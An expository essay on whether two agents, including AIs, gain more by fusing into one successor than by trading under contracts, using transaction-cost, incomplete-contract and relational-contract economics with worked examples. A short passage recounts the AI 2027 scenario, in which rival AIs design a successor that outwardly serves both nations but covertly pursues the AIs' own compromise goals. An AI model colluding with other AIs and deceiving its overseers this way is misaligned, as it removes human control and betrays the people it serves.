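# When agents do better to fuse into one than to trade by contract

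## What fusing means and how it differs from trading

Two agents that want different things can often do better by cooperating, which they can do in two broad ways. They can trade by contract, where each keeps its own goals and property and exchanges goods or promises with the other. Or they can fuse, where they build a single agent that pursues a weighted combination of both goals and give it everything they own. Economists have studied a closely related choice since the 1930s, when they began to ask why companies exist. The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) raised the choice for artificial minds in *trade or merge?*, a short message to a mailing list about advanced AI.

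Dai first considered two corporations. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these losses but take on more agency costs, the losses that arise because someone acting for another has different interests. Dai suggested that two AIs could do better by creating a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of what the two want, and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no private interests to divert it, so the agency costs would not continue indefinitely. The two originals would only need to check, while building it, that it will pursue the agreed goal.

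Much of the comparison depends on Dai's claim that trade between AIs keeps the same transaction costs (the costs of finding, bargaining over, monitoring and enforcing an exchange). Dai offers no argument for this claim. An AI that can verify the goals of a new mind can probably also verify other things, such as whether its partner has delivered the goods or locked up the collateral. The ability that makes fusion easier may therefore lower the transaction costs of contracts too. Dai comes closest to answering this objection by observing that checking a mind during its construction seems much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. That is plausible, but it is a claim about engineering, and the whole comparison is sensitive to it.

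Dai also worried that the argument seems to require every intelligence to be an optimizer with a definite goal, a view Dai had argued against. The suggested fix was that an intelligence with other aims, such as answering philosophical questions, might settle those first and treat whatever remained as optimization.

### Utilities, weights and fallbacks

A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an agent acts to make that number as high as it can on average. A follow-up message in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes an AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staples, which we will call Clip and Staple. To illustrate with invented numbers, we will assume each owns one factory, which is better at making what the other wants. Clip's factory can make 40 paperclips or 100 staples, and Staple's can make 100 paperclips or 40 staples.

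If the factories have nothing to do with each other, each makes what it likes and gets 40. This is the fallback, what each agent gets without an agreement or fusion. If they trade perfectly, each makes what it is good at, they swap the output, and each gets 100.

Now suppose they fuse. The new agent needs weights, the numbers that fix how much each original agent's utility counts. Let *w* be the weight on paperclips and 1 − *w* the weight on staples, so that the fused agent maximizes

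*w* × (paperclips) + (1 − *w*) × (staples).

At Clip's old factory, the fused agent compares 40*w* with 100(1 − *w*) and makes paperclips only if *w* is above 5/7, about 0.71. At Staple's old factory, it compares 100*w* with 40(1 − *w*) and makes paperclips if *w* is above 2/7, about 0.29. For any weight between those two numbers, it produces 100 of each, the same as under perfect trade. If *w* is above 0.71, it produces 140 paperclips and no staples, which Staple would never agree to because its fallback is 40 staples.

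Bargaining should determine the weights. One popular version of the idea, called a "values handshake", ties them to power. In a passage on LessWrong's page about *value handshakes*, Scott Alexander says two superintelligences could avoid a war by merging into one that holds both sets of values, weighted by each side's strength or chance of winning.

The fused agent and the perfect trade reached the same outcome because of a more general result. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) proves it for two parties who jointly build a machine. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both parties. This is the case exactly when the policy maximizes a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, for some non-negative weights that add up to 1. The proof plots each policy as a point, with one party's expected utility along each axis. Since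 the machine can randomize between policies, the points fill out a convex shape. Every point on the shape's outer edge has a straight line that touches the shape there, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

So when a trade can't be changed to make one agent better off without making another worse off, some fused agent would have chosen the same outcome. Fusing adds no outcomes that ideal bargaining couldn't reach, and the case for it must depend on how far real bargaining falls short of the ideal.

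The simple formula above works when the two agents have the same beliefs. Each expectation in the theorem is based on that party's own beliefs, so if the parties disagree about how the world works, a machine with one set of beliefs and a fixed weighted sum of utilities will not in general be Pareto optimal. Critch shows that the machine must instead calculate each party's expected utility using that party's beliefs, and must shift priority over time towards whichever party's beliefs better predicted what the machine observed.

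### Coase's question

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices coordinate production as well as economists say. Inside a firm, a worker moves from one department to another because someone orders it, not because relative prices have changed. Coase answered that using the price mechanism is costly, because people have to find out what the prices are and negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. Long contracts avoid some of these costs, but the further ahead they run, the less the buyer can say about what it will want. A firm replaces many such contracts with one, under which the worker agrees, in return for pay, to obey directions within limits.

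That raises the opposite puzzle of why one giant firm doesn't run everything. Coase thought that as a firm grows, each further transaction costs more to organize, and the person directing the firm makes more mistakes about where resources should go. The firm therefore expands until organizing one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market or organizing it in another firm.

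In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) recalled his earlier result that when transaction costs are zero, the parties negotiate the arrangements that maximize wealth, whoever held which rights to begin with. Clip and Staple are in this limiting case when they trade perfectly, so they have no reason to fuse.

Coase's method applies to artificial agents, since it only compares the costs of two ways of coordinating, but the particular costs may differ for them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that the theory of organizations is based on costs that come from human incentives and information, so the boundary of the firm becomes an open question once AI systems carry out many of the transactions. The cost least certain to apply to AI agents is the rising cost of management, which in Coase's account stops a firm from taking over the whole economy.

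### Merged companies, shared goals and single successors

People use the word "merger" for several very different arrangements, the most familiar being a merger of ownership. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario about rival AI companies, NeuroMorph merges into a larger rival. Its shareholders receive 40% of the combined company and its chief executive becomes president. The combined company owns all the assets, but everyone who works there still has the goals they had before. That is why Dai counted agency costs against corporate mergers, and why a corporate merger isn't fusion in the sense used here.

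Alternatively, both agents could survive and rewrite their own goals into a common one. Dai proposed this for minds that can modify themselves but cannot merge, and thought it would work just as well if someone, such as a trusted third party, could verify and enforce the change. That condition is hard to meet because each side has to establish what an existing mind now wants, which Dai considered the harder kind of checking, and because both still hold their own assets if one turns out to have cheated.

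The two must also adopt the same weights. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a study of compromise between distant agents, notes that players who maximize differently weighted sums can leave gains from trade unclaimed. Suppose Clip and Staple each adopt a mixed goal, but Clip puts a weight of 0.8 on paperclips and Staple puts only 0.2 on them. Clip's factory still makes 40 paperclips and Staple's still makes 40 staples, so they gain nothing over the fallback.

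Fusion proper means building one successor that holds everything, with neither original left to act on its old goal. For example, in *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, the leading American and Chinese AIs design a successor named Consensus-1, which replaces them both. Its official goal is for both nations to flourish, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals.

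The 2026 scenario also has a Consensus-1, but there it enforces a contract. Three AIs agree to divide space 50–25–25 and design Consensus-1 to hold everyone to the deal. All three survive with their goals intact and expect to collect their shares, so this is trade by contract. Earlier in the story, two of the three interleave hundreds of thousands of their copies in one organization, which the AI Futures Project likens to a corporate merger, but they still bargain for separate shares at the end.

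An organization made up of copies of one AI is a further, separate case. In *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model of how AI changes the size of firms, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) observe that copies of a single model share the same parameters and can pursue a common objective. In a 2019 post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai argued that a company staffed by copies loyal to one person would avoid nearly all the coordination costs that come from differing values. Such a company may grow very large, but no agents have fused, because the copies had the same goal from the start. The example shows what running a fused agent might be like, but it leaves out the difficulty of getting two agents with different goals to become one.

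### When to fuse

The comparison can now take a definite form. Two agents should fuse when

(joint value under fusion) − (costs of agreeing, verifying and running it) > (joint value of the best available trade),

and when each of them also gets more than its fallback. The right-hand side already has the transaction costs taken out. "Best available" matters as well, because the rival to fusion is the cleverest contract the two could manage, with whatever deposits, inspectors and guarantees they can arrange.

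In the factory example, if haggling and inspection use up 15 of each side's 100 under trade, and designing, checking and running a successor uses up 10 of each side's 100 under fusion, then trade gives a joint value of 170 and fusion gives 180. Each agent gets 90 from fusing, against a fallback of 40, so they should fuse. If better inspection reduces the loss under trade to 5 each, while the factories and the agents' goals stay the same, trade is worth 190 and they should stay separate.

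The example added paperclips to staples for simplicity. Utility functions have no common unit (multiplying all of Clip's numbers by a thousand would not change its behavior), so "joint value" needs a measure that both sides accept. Companies use money. Other agents might use a resource that both find useful, such as energy or computing power. Agents with no such resource have to agree on an exchange rate when they agree on the weights, and the time and resources this takes belong on the left-hand side.

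The condition about fallbacks is there because both agents have to consent, and a larger total does not guarantee that they will. In Dai's original version of the paperclip and staple AIs, each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite object, and nothing otherwise, so they cannot both succeed. Suppose a fused agent could reach the paperclip target with probability 0.9 and the staple target with probability 0.88, while each AI on its own would have a 0.3 chance of reaching its target. With equal weights, the fused agent pursues paperclips. Total expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but the staple AI's drops from 0.3 to zero, so it refuses to fuse.

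A coin toss would make the deal acceptable to both sides, giving them 0.45 and 0.44, but an ordinary expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a toss to its best single option. Dai concluded that agents acting for groups may need a broader notion of rationality than the standard one. A more modest remedy is to commit to the toss before the successor starts work. Critch's model allows this, since the machine may draw a random number at the outset and stick to whichever policy the draw selects.

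The fallback also sets only the minimum each agent will accept. An agent that could get 85 by trading will not accept 50 from a fusion, however much the fusion adds in total. If the two can easily transfer value to each other, they can divide a larger total so that both do better than by trading. If they can't, or if the bargaining drags on, they may not form a joint agent. Critch expects parties in that position to fall back on separate, competing machines.

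To apply the rule, one has to ask how much these two agents would lose by trading, given that contracts have gaps and there may be nobody to enforce a promise, and whether a commitment device would reduce those losses using fewer resources than fusion. The next questions are which losses would remain inside a fused agent, whether partial fusion would avoid them, and how the two would agree on weights and hand over their assets without either cheating. One can then check the answers against the record of firms, states and organisms, and only then is it worth asking what they imply for AI systems.

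## What incomplete contracts cost the two sides

Coase noticed that contracts get harder to write the further ahead they run, but he gave no way to tell when this difficulty would be expensive. Later economists traced much of the expense to one sequence of events. One side spends heavily on something that only its partner can use, the contract turns out not to settle what happens next, and the partner then asks for better terms. Such a contract is incomplete, meaning that it leaves some future events uncovered or covers them in terms that no enforcer can check. Most of the loss comes from what the two sides do, or decide not to do, because they expect this to happen.

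### When trade goes badly

From the 1970s, Oliver Williamson turned Coase's question into a field called transaction-cost economics and worked out when trade between separate firms is likely to go wrong. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) lists his factors as bounded rationality, opportunism, uncertainty and asset specificity.

Specificity matters most. An investment is specific to a partner when it is worth much less with anyone else, as when a company builds a power station beside one coal mine. Before building, the company can choose among many mines, and competition between them protects it. Afterwards, only one mine can supply it cheaply. Uncertainty matters because two sides who knew the future could fix the terms of every delivery in advance. Bounded rationality, meaning the limits on what people can foresee, calculate and write down, prevents them from covering every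 possibility in a longer contract. Opportunism is the willingness to exploit the gaps that remain, and without it the two sides could safely leave their contract vague.

These conditions multiply rather than add. Without specificity, a side that gets a bad offer goes elsewhere, and without uncertainty the contract has no gaps to exploit. Williamson also gave weight to frequency, for a more mundane reason. Merging two firms or setting up a private tribunal costs about the same whether they trade once or a thousand times, so it pays only for partners who deal often. (Frequent dealing also gives each side future business to lose, which can keep it honest.)

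### Hold-up

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, give a numerical example of the danger. A press owner installs a printing press for a publisher at a rent of $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off its purchase costs $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. A second publisher would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500. The owner loses money at that price but would lose more by refusing, so the publisher can take about $2,000 a day from the owner. If there were no second publisher, the owner could only move the press, which is worth $1,000 a day elsewhere, and $3,000 a day would be at risk.

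This is hold-up, in which one side demands better terms after the other has made an investment it cannot recover elsewhere. The press owner can also hold up the newspaper, which can't wait a week for another press, by inventing a breakdown and asking for more. Even a clear contract doesn't fully protect either side. The owner's threat to pull out the press is credible even if a court would eventually forbid it, because a short delay would hurt the newspaper so much. Courts can also take years. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium and was still in litigation over them almost three years later.

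The same exposure can arise with AI agents. Hydari and Muzaffar describe software companies that let a general-purpose agent deal with the customer and call on the companies' products as needed. If a company tailors its product to how one such agent ranks and chooses tools, the agent's owner can exploit that investment.

A rent cut moves money from one side to the other without creating a joint loss by itself. The joint loss comes from the precautions the two sides take. The publisher keeps a standby press it would otherwise not need, and both sides hold larger stocks and choose less specialized equipment to avoid getting locked in. Klein and colleagues concluded that as assets become more specific, one owner becomes more likely to hold them all. They explicitly assumed that the costs of contracting rise faster with specificity than the costs of running everything inside one firm.

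They also saw that buying the press does not give the firm the skill to maintain it. If only one employee knows how, that employee may still be able to cheat the owner.

### What ownership changes

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, pointed out that this account doesn't explain why buying a supplier's firm would end the hold-up, since the supplier is still self-interested as an employee. They also asked why a merger would ever make things worse. A buyer could acquire its supplier, leave the old owner in charge, pay him exactly what he earned before, and step in only when that increases the two sides' total gain. If this worked, nothing would limit the size of firms.

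Their answer begins with residual control rights, the owner's right to decide how an asset is used wherever the contract doesn't specify it. If a publisher unexpectedly wants a second print run and the contract doesn't cover one, whoever owns the press decides. The buyer in the puzzle cannot credibly promise to step in only when it is useful, because residual rights are the powers that nobody could specify in advance.

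In their model, two managers sign a contract that settles only who owns what. Each then invests in the relationship, and later they bargain over how to use the assets. Bargaining is free and both know all the facts, so they always choose the best use in the end. They split the gain from agreeing equally, and each starts from what it would get if the talks failed. A manager therefore invests up to the point where

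½ × (marginal net return if talks fail) + ½ × (marginal net return if they agree) = 0,

whereas the best joint outcome requires the second return alone to be zero. The talks never do fail, but the possibility takes half the weight in every investment decision.

Ownership matters because it changes what happens if talks fail. Under the model's simplest assumptions, a manager who owns everything invests too much, because investing also improves their position if there is no deal, and a manager who owns nothing invests too little. If one side barely cares how the assets are used, the other should own them all. If each side cares mainly about its own assets, the two should stay separate. Buying out a partner therefore has a drawback even when the new owner is competent, which Coase's explanation, based on rising management costs, did not capture.

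*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) narrowed the definition of ownership to the right to exclude others from an asset, and extended the theory to employees. In its example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that will be worth 240 to a tycoon, but only if it is served on a particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need the agreement of both the skipper and the tycoon. The chef expects a third of the 240, or 80, which is less than the 100 spent, and so doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, he can easily replace the skipper, so the chef has to bargain only with him, expects half, or 120, and learns the cuisine.

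Suppose the skipper can also add 240 by spending 100 on studying the local islands. Now the tycoon should own the yacht even though he invests nothing, because if either employee owned it, the other would not invest. Hart and Moore also considered giving the galley to the chef and the hull to the skipper. Neither part is any use alone, so anyone who wanted to profit from the yacht would need both owners to agree, which is why such assets should have the same owner.

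### Putting a number on the loss

Consider two agents, A and B, who will share a surplus of 30 if neither invests. A can spend 40 on adapting to B, which raises the surplus to 100. B can spend 10 on an improvement that adds another 30 whether or not A adapts. Both investments are worth making. Together they raise the surplus to 130 at a cost of 50, which leaves 80. But suppose no enforcer can check the investments or the surplus, so A and B can only divide the surplus after the money is spent.

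If they divide the surplus equally, A would get 35 of the extra 70 that adapting would create. Adapting costs 40, so A doesn't do it. B would get 15 from an improvement that costs 10, so B makes it. The surplus is 60, which leaves 50 after costs.

Now suppose A owns the assets they both use and, as owner, could get 60% of any surplus without B's help. They split the remaining 40% equally, following Grossman and Hart's rule, so A ends up with 80%. Adapting now brings A 56 and costs 40. B would get only 6 from its improvement, so it stops investing. The total is 60.

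| A's share | Does A adapt? | Does B invest? | A's gain after costs | B's gain after costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | Yes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 80% | Yes | No | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 60% | Yes | Yes | 38 | 42 | 80 |

The last row weakens this example's case for fusion, because any share for A between about 57% and 67% would make both agents invest. They can't write 60% into the contract, because an enforcer who can't measure the surplus can't enforce a share of it, and Hart and Moore rule out profit-sharing agreements in their model. Ownership can't be finely adjusted either, and the possible divisions here give A either 50% or 80%. Still, two agents with several assets to divide should look for a division that gives A a bargaining position near 60% before they consider anything more drastic.

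The same arithmetic applies to any specific investment that costs *c* and brings the two agents a joint gain *g*, of which the investor expects to keep a share *s*. The investor goes ahead if *sg* is greater than *c*, but the pair would want the investment whenever *g* is greater than *c*. So if *c* lies between *sg* and *g*, the investment doesn't happen and the pair loses *g* − *c*. In the example, the missing adaptation costs them 30 under equal shares, and the missing improvement costs them 20 when A is the owner. Standby equipment, haggling and lawsuits add to these losses. Grossman and Hart leave out haggling because they assume managers bargain at no cost, but it was one of Williamson's main concerns.

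A fused agent has nobody to bargain with once it has invested, so it would reach 80 before the costs of fusing. If the best trade the two can manage is A's ownership, which yields 60, fusion is better only if agreeing on it, checking it and running it cost less than 20 in total.

The loss also depends heavily on what an enforcer can check. Suppose an enforcer could verify only whether A has adapted. B could then promise A a payment of 8 for adapting. With equal shares, A would gain 35 plus 8 at a cost of 40, so it would adapt. B would still make its own improvement, and the total would be 80. Similarly, in Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides reach the best outcome regardless of who owns which assets if the contract can specify either the investments or the later use of the assets, or if it can transfer the benefits.

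### Can the two sides write around the gaps?

Grossman and Hart assumed that the parties couldn't describe the future well enough to put it in a contract. Yet the managers in their model foresee, on average, how much each investment will pay, and choose accordingly. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) described this as a tension between assuming that people are rational and assuming that transaction costs constrain them.

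In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) formalized the tension as a theorem. In their simplest example, a buyer will need one good out of many, but nobody can yet describe which. The right good will be worth *v* and any other nothing. The contract lets the seller describe a good when the time comes, and the buyer either accepts it and pays *v* or rejects it and pays nothing. The seller therefore has an incentive to supply the right good, even though nobody described it in advance.

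Their general result works the same way. Parties who can't list future events can still list how much each of them might gain or lose, and agree in advance on how to divide those gains. They fill in the physical details when the time comes. The hard part is making them report the gains truthfully, which the contract does with challenges and fines.

Suppose A reports that a service is worth 60 to it when it is really worth 100. B challenges the report, and A must immediately pay B a large fine. B then offers A a choice between the service and 61 in cash. A prefers the service, which exposes the lie. If the report had been true, A would have taken the cash, and B would have had to pay twice the fine to a third party. Both sides can work this out beforehand, so A tells the truth, B doesn't challenge, and nobody pays a fine.

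This could seriously weaken the case for fusion. In the example above, A and B both know whether A adapted, though no enforcer does. If a scheme of this kind can get them to reveal this, trade reaches the full 80 and fusion adds nothing.

One of the theorem's conditions shows where foresight matters. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works hard and red if he shirks, though color doesn't affect a widget's value. An employer who foresaw this could pay only for blue widgets, but one who didn't would have to pay according to quality, which depends partly on luck, so the worker would bear that risk. The challenges can't recover the missing information because they reveal only what the parties care about, and neither cares about color. Maskin and Tirole say that virtually all the incomplete-contract models they know of meet their conditions. They accept that transaction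 costs matter in practice and conclude that economists need a better theory of limited rationality to explain why.

### Renegotiation

The challenges work because some of the threatened outcomes are bad for both sides, but if such an outcome arises, both would rather abandon the contract. Suppose B's challenge fails and B owes a large fine to a third party. A and B can do better by agreeing to keep the money and split it. But if A expects a share, A may deliberately make an honest challenge fail, so the threat no longer keeps A truthful.

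Hart and Moore (1999) wrote *Foundations of incomplete contracts* partly in answer to Maskin and Tirole. In their model, contracts are incomplete because many different goods might turn out to be the right one and the two sides can't bind themselves not to renegotiate. A contract may then achieve no more than having no contract at all, and the loss from hold-up returns in full.

Maskin and Tirole asked why rational parties would leave themselves free to renegotiate. The parties could register their contract with an arbitrator and add a clause that lets whoever reveals a secret second contract collect a large penalty from the other, so that neither would dare to sign one. Oliver Hart pointed out that the parties might still get around this by dealing through a middleman. Maskin and Tirole's other remedy was to replace the third party's fine with a lottery between the two sides, designed so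 that B dreads having to pay but A places no value on receiving the payment. This requires at least B to dislike risk. The lottery would fail between two agents like Clip, which values every paperclip equally and so doesn't mind risk in paperclips.

How strong the renegotiation reply is therefore depends on how well the agents can commit not to renegotiate. People find this hard, partly because courts don't stop two willing parties from changing their contract. Agents that could reliably do it would be in the situation Maskin and Tirole describe, and would have less reason to fuse.

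### Small doubts

The scheme also relies on common knowledge, meaning that both sides know what the good is worth, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) showed in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* that even a tiny departure from common knowledge causes problems. They studied the challenge scheme of John Moore and Rafael Repullo, whose conditions Maskin and Tirole use in their proof.

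Suppose a buyer and a seller each get a nearly perfect signal of what a good is worth, and buyers always report their signals honestly. A seller who thinks the good is valuable hears the buyer call it poor. Since she trusts his report, she concludes that her own signal may be wrong and doesn't risk the fine for a false challenge. A buyer can therefore safely understate the value, so buyers won't always be honest. Aghion and colleagues proved that truthful reporting fails however small the doubt about the value is, and that a wide class of similar schemes has bad equilibria under some arbitrarily small doubt. They suggested that outside options can help and can be thought of as ownership of an asset, which connects this remedy to Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership.

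The result allows for very general kinds of doubt. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, reasonably objects that each side typically knows its own preferences better than the other side, and studies only doubts that fit this pattern.

Experiments with people give the schemes little support. In *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, Aghion, Fehr and colleagues tested the Moore–Repullo scheme on buyers and sellers in a laboratory. It failed to produce the truth in a substantial number of cases even when everyone knew exactly what the good was worth, so doubts about value can't explain those failures. A more likely cause is that people reason badly through several stages, or suspect that their partner will. Software agents could plausibly do better on both counts, so for them this evidence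 is a weaker objection to the schemes than the 2012 theorem is.

### What greater ability would fix

Far more capable agents would presumably write much better contracts. They could consider more possible futures, draft a clause for each, and easily read a million clauses. Hydari and Muzaffar expect AI agents to lower the costs of finding suppliers, coordinating their work, monitoring it, and revising plans when a step fails.

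Some gaps in human contracts may also come from feelings. *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (Klein, 2013) reviews rival explanations for these gaps, including Hart's later work with Maija Halonen-Akatwijuka on why people leave out events they could easily foresee. In that work, the terms agreed for one event become a reference point, and the two sides may quarrel over whether they deserve similar terms in another. Agents who don't feel aggrieved would not have this reason to leave events out.

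The savings from better foresight and drafting could still be smaller than they look. If Maskin and Tirole are right, rational parties lose little when they have difficulty describing the future, so long as they can predict their gains and hold each other to the scheme. Capable agents could then mostly work around that difficulty without better foresight.

Scott observes in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* that the economists' ideal schemes depend on perfect and costless enforcement, while real courts often lack the information to verify what the parties did. Making the parties cleverer doesn't give the judge more evidence, and it may make the judge's job harder, since an agent that is good at adapting to its partner is probably also good at appearing to adapt. Hydari and Muzaffar predict that companies will keep control of work that is costly to check, such as signing off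 an audit, even when AI agents make it easy to outsource the rest. They support this with theory and illustrations rather than measurements, but it fits the example of A and B, where one verifiable fact was worth 30.

Some investments are harder to verify than others. If A adapts to B by retooling a factory, an inspector can look at the machines. If A adapts by learning how B works, there is little to inspect in a human employee, but an inspector could test copies of a software agent saved before and after it learned. So the loss might be smaller for software agents, provided the enforcer's abilities keep up with those of the parties.

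Private information can make two agents miss a worthwhile trade even if both calculate perfectly. Suppose B values a job at 100 and A's cost of doing it is either 20 or 80 with equal probability, which only A knows. B makes a single final offer. An offer of 80 always succeeds and leaves B with 20. An offer of 20 succeeds half the time and leaves B with 80 when it does, or 40 on average. B therefore offers 20, and half the time they miss a trade worth 20 to them jointly, an average loss of 10. Greater intelligence would not change B's best offer unless it helped B find out A's cost. A could tell B the truth, but if A's cost were 20, A would prefer B to believe it was 80.

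That leaves situations that neither side has conceived of. In Maskin and Tirole's model, the parties don't need to describe the future, but they do need to assign probabilities to what they might gain or lose, and nobody can do that for something they haven't thought of. More capable agents would overlook less, but they would also invent more, and a partner's inventions are among the hardest things to anticipate, so they might not face fewer surprises. Ownership is a crude way to handle surprises, because the owner decides what to do whatever happens. The loss from unforeseen situations is the hardest part to estimate, since neither agent can value investments it hasn't imagined making.

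## What happens to repeated trade when nobody enforces it

The contracts discussed so far had an enforcer, even if it couldn't check everything. But no court can make two powerful states obey it, and the same would be true of any two agents stronger than the police. Such agents can still trade if they expect to meet again, because a side that cheats may lose its partner. In a self-enforcing agreement, each side keeps its word only because it would lose more from the end of cooperation than it would gain by cheating.

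Repeated trade without enforcement works surprisingly well between patient agents whose relative strength stays about the same. When one side is growing stronger, patience can make things worse.

### Promises backed by future business

Informal agreements that nobody enforces are common within firms and between them. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) call them relational contracts in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*. Unlike a court, the partners can act on anything they both see, and they can decide what counts as good work after seeing it.

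This would have helped A and B in the earlier investment example, who ended up with a total of 50 instead of 80 because A didn't adapt to B. Suppose they face the same choice every year, and B promises to pay A 8 for each year in which A adapts. B can see whether A has done so. A then gets 33 a year instead of 30, and B gets 47 instead of 20. Once A has adapted, B could save 8 by refusing to pay, but A would never adapt again and B would lose 27 in every later year. B would gain from refusing only if it valued each year's income at less than about 23% of the previous year's.

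Baker and colleagues' general condition for such an agreement to hold is

*T* ≤ (*S* − *S*₀) / *r*,

where *T* is the most that the two sides together could gain by breaking their promises, *S* is their joint value per period under the agreement, *S*₀ is the best joint value they could get per period after it broke down, and *r* is the interest rate per period. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) had found much the same requirement for agreements between a firm and its employee.

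The fallback *S*₀ may be better than it looks. After a quarrel, A and B would not have to go back to 50 a year, because they could give A all the assets and reach 60. They would then lose 20 a year instead of 30. A good enough fallback can even destroy a better agreement. If the interest rate is 20% and the temptation is 8, the agreement has to beat the fallback by at least 1.6 a year. If A and B discovered a court-enforced contract worth 79, their informal agreement, worth 80, would collapse because it would beat the new fallback by only 1.

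That costs them only 1 a year, though, because an agreement that fails the condition must be worth less than *r* × *T* a period more than the fallback. With an interest rate of 5% and a temptation of 8, that limit is 0.4 a year. If the failed agreement was the ideal one, fusion could recover no more than that. Patient partners therefore have little to gain from fusing to avoid this loss, unless a single betrayal would bring in far more than a year's business.

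Ownership affects how tempting it is to break a promise. Suppose a buyer promises a supplier 80 for goods worth 100 to the buyer and 40 to anyone else. If the buyer owns the workshop and everything made in it, it can take the goods without paying and save the whole 80. If the supplier owns the workshop, a buyer who breaks the promise still has to bargain for the goods. They would settle halfway between 40 and 100, at 70, so the buyer would save only 10. But under supplier ownership, the supplier has a reason to waste effort raising the goods' value to others, and if outside prices swing widely, one side or the other will often want to abandon the agreed price. Baker and colleagues conclude that single ownership of both stages suits markets with volatile prices. If interest rates are low enough, either arrangement reaches the best outcome, so ownership no longer matters.

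Their model also supports Williamson's argument that a firm can't buy its supplier, keep paying exactly what the market would have paid, and step in only when the market would do badly. Once the buyer owns the goods, that payment is only an informal promise. The buyer saves money by breaking it and has no reason to keep it, because the worst that can follow is a return to the market, which would leave the pair no worse off than keeping the promise.

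All this assumes that each side knows how much the other values the relationship, which Halac (2012) considers often unrealistic. A partner that secretly plans to leave next year has almost nothing to lose by breaking its promises, yet they look the same as anyone else's.

### Sharing good and bad luck

Agents can also trade to protect each other against bad luck. Suppose that in each period a coin toss gives 4 units of food to one of two agents and nothing to the other. The food can't be stored, and each agent's utility is the square root of what it eats. An agent on its own gets a utility of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. If the two always split the food equally, each gets √2, or about 1.414, in every period. But nobody can make the lucky agent hand over 2 of its 4 units.

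Whether it does so depends on its discount factor, β, which measures patience. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 cares 90% as much about the next period as about this one. The factor also reflects the chance that there won't be a next period, so an agent that expects its partner to disappear behaves like an impatient one.

If the lucky agent shares, it gets √2 now and in every later period, which is worth √2/(1 − β). If it keeps everything, its partner stops trading with it, and it gets 2 now and an average of 1 from then on, which is worth 2 + β/(1 − β). Multiplying both by (1 − β) shows that the agent shares if

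√2 ≥ 2 − β, which means β ≥ 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

This is a simple case of the model in Kocherlakota's *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1993), which proves that ending all trade is the harshest punishment either side can credibly threaten, so no other threat would lower the threshold. The threshold is already low, since an agent with a discount factor of exactly 0.586 discounts the future as if the interest rate were 71% per period.

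Less patient agents can still share part of the food. Let the lucky one keep *x* and give away 4 − *x*. It stays in the arrangement if

(1 − β/2) √*x* + (β/2) √(4 − *x*) ≥ 2 − β.

The two do best by choosing the smallest *x* that satisfies this and is at least 2. With β = 0.5, *x* is 2.56, since 0.75 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 1.5. The average utility is then (1.6 + 1.2)/2 = 1.4, which is 97% of the way from 1 to 1.414.

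| Discount factor | Lucky agent keeps | Average utility | Share of the possible gain | Implied weight on the lucky agent | Income fusion could waste and still match trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.586 or more | 2.00 | 1.414 | 100% | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.56 | 1.400 | 97% | 0.57 | 2% |
| 1/3 | 3.41 | 1.308 | 74% | 0.71 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 3.81 | 1.195 | 47% | 0.82 | 29% |

The last column gives the comparison in units of food. An agent would get a utility of 1.4 every period from eating 1.96 units every period, so a fused agent that used more than 2% of the food to run itself would do worse than trade at β = 0.5. Only very impatient agents, or agents who doubt that they will meet again, have much to gain from fusing to share this kind of risk.

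A fused agent with equal weights gives each side 2 units whoever wins the toss. The traders at β = 0.5 behave like a fused agent that raises its weight on whichever side wins the toss to 4/7 (about 0.57). They have to shift the weights because the winner would otherwise leave.

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, found a rule for these shifts. In their model, a firm employs a worker who dislikes risk, and either can leave at any time and hire or work at the market wage instead. Each market wage has a range of contract wages around it that both would accept. The contract wage stays the same until it falls outside the current range, and then it moves just far enough to get back in. Suppose the contract wage is 10. If a boom shifts the acceptable range to between 11 and 14, the wage rises to 11. It stays at 11 when the boom ends, so long as 11 is still in the range.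 If a slump then makes the range 6 to 9, the wage drops to 9.

A side that was once tempted to leave may therefore keep its better terms long after the temptation has passed. Kocherlakota reaches a similar result for two agents who both dislike risk. He also shows that if they are patient enough to sustain some form of full risk sharing, the best arrangement settles into full risk sharing in the long run, however they begin.

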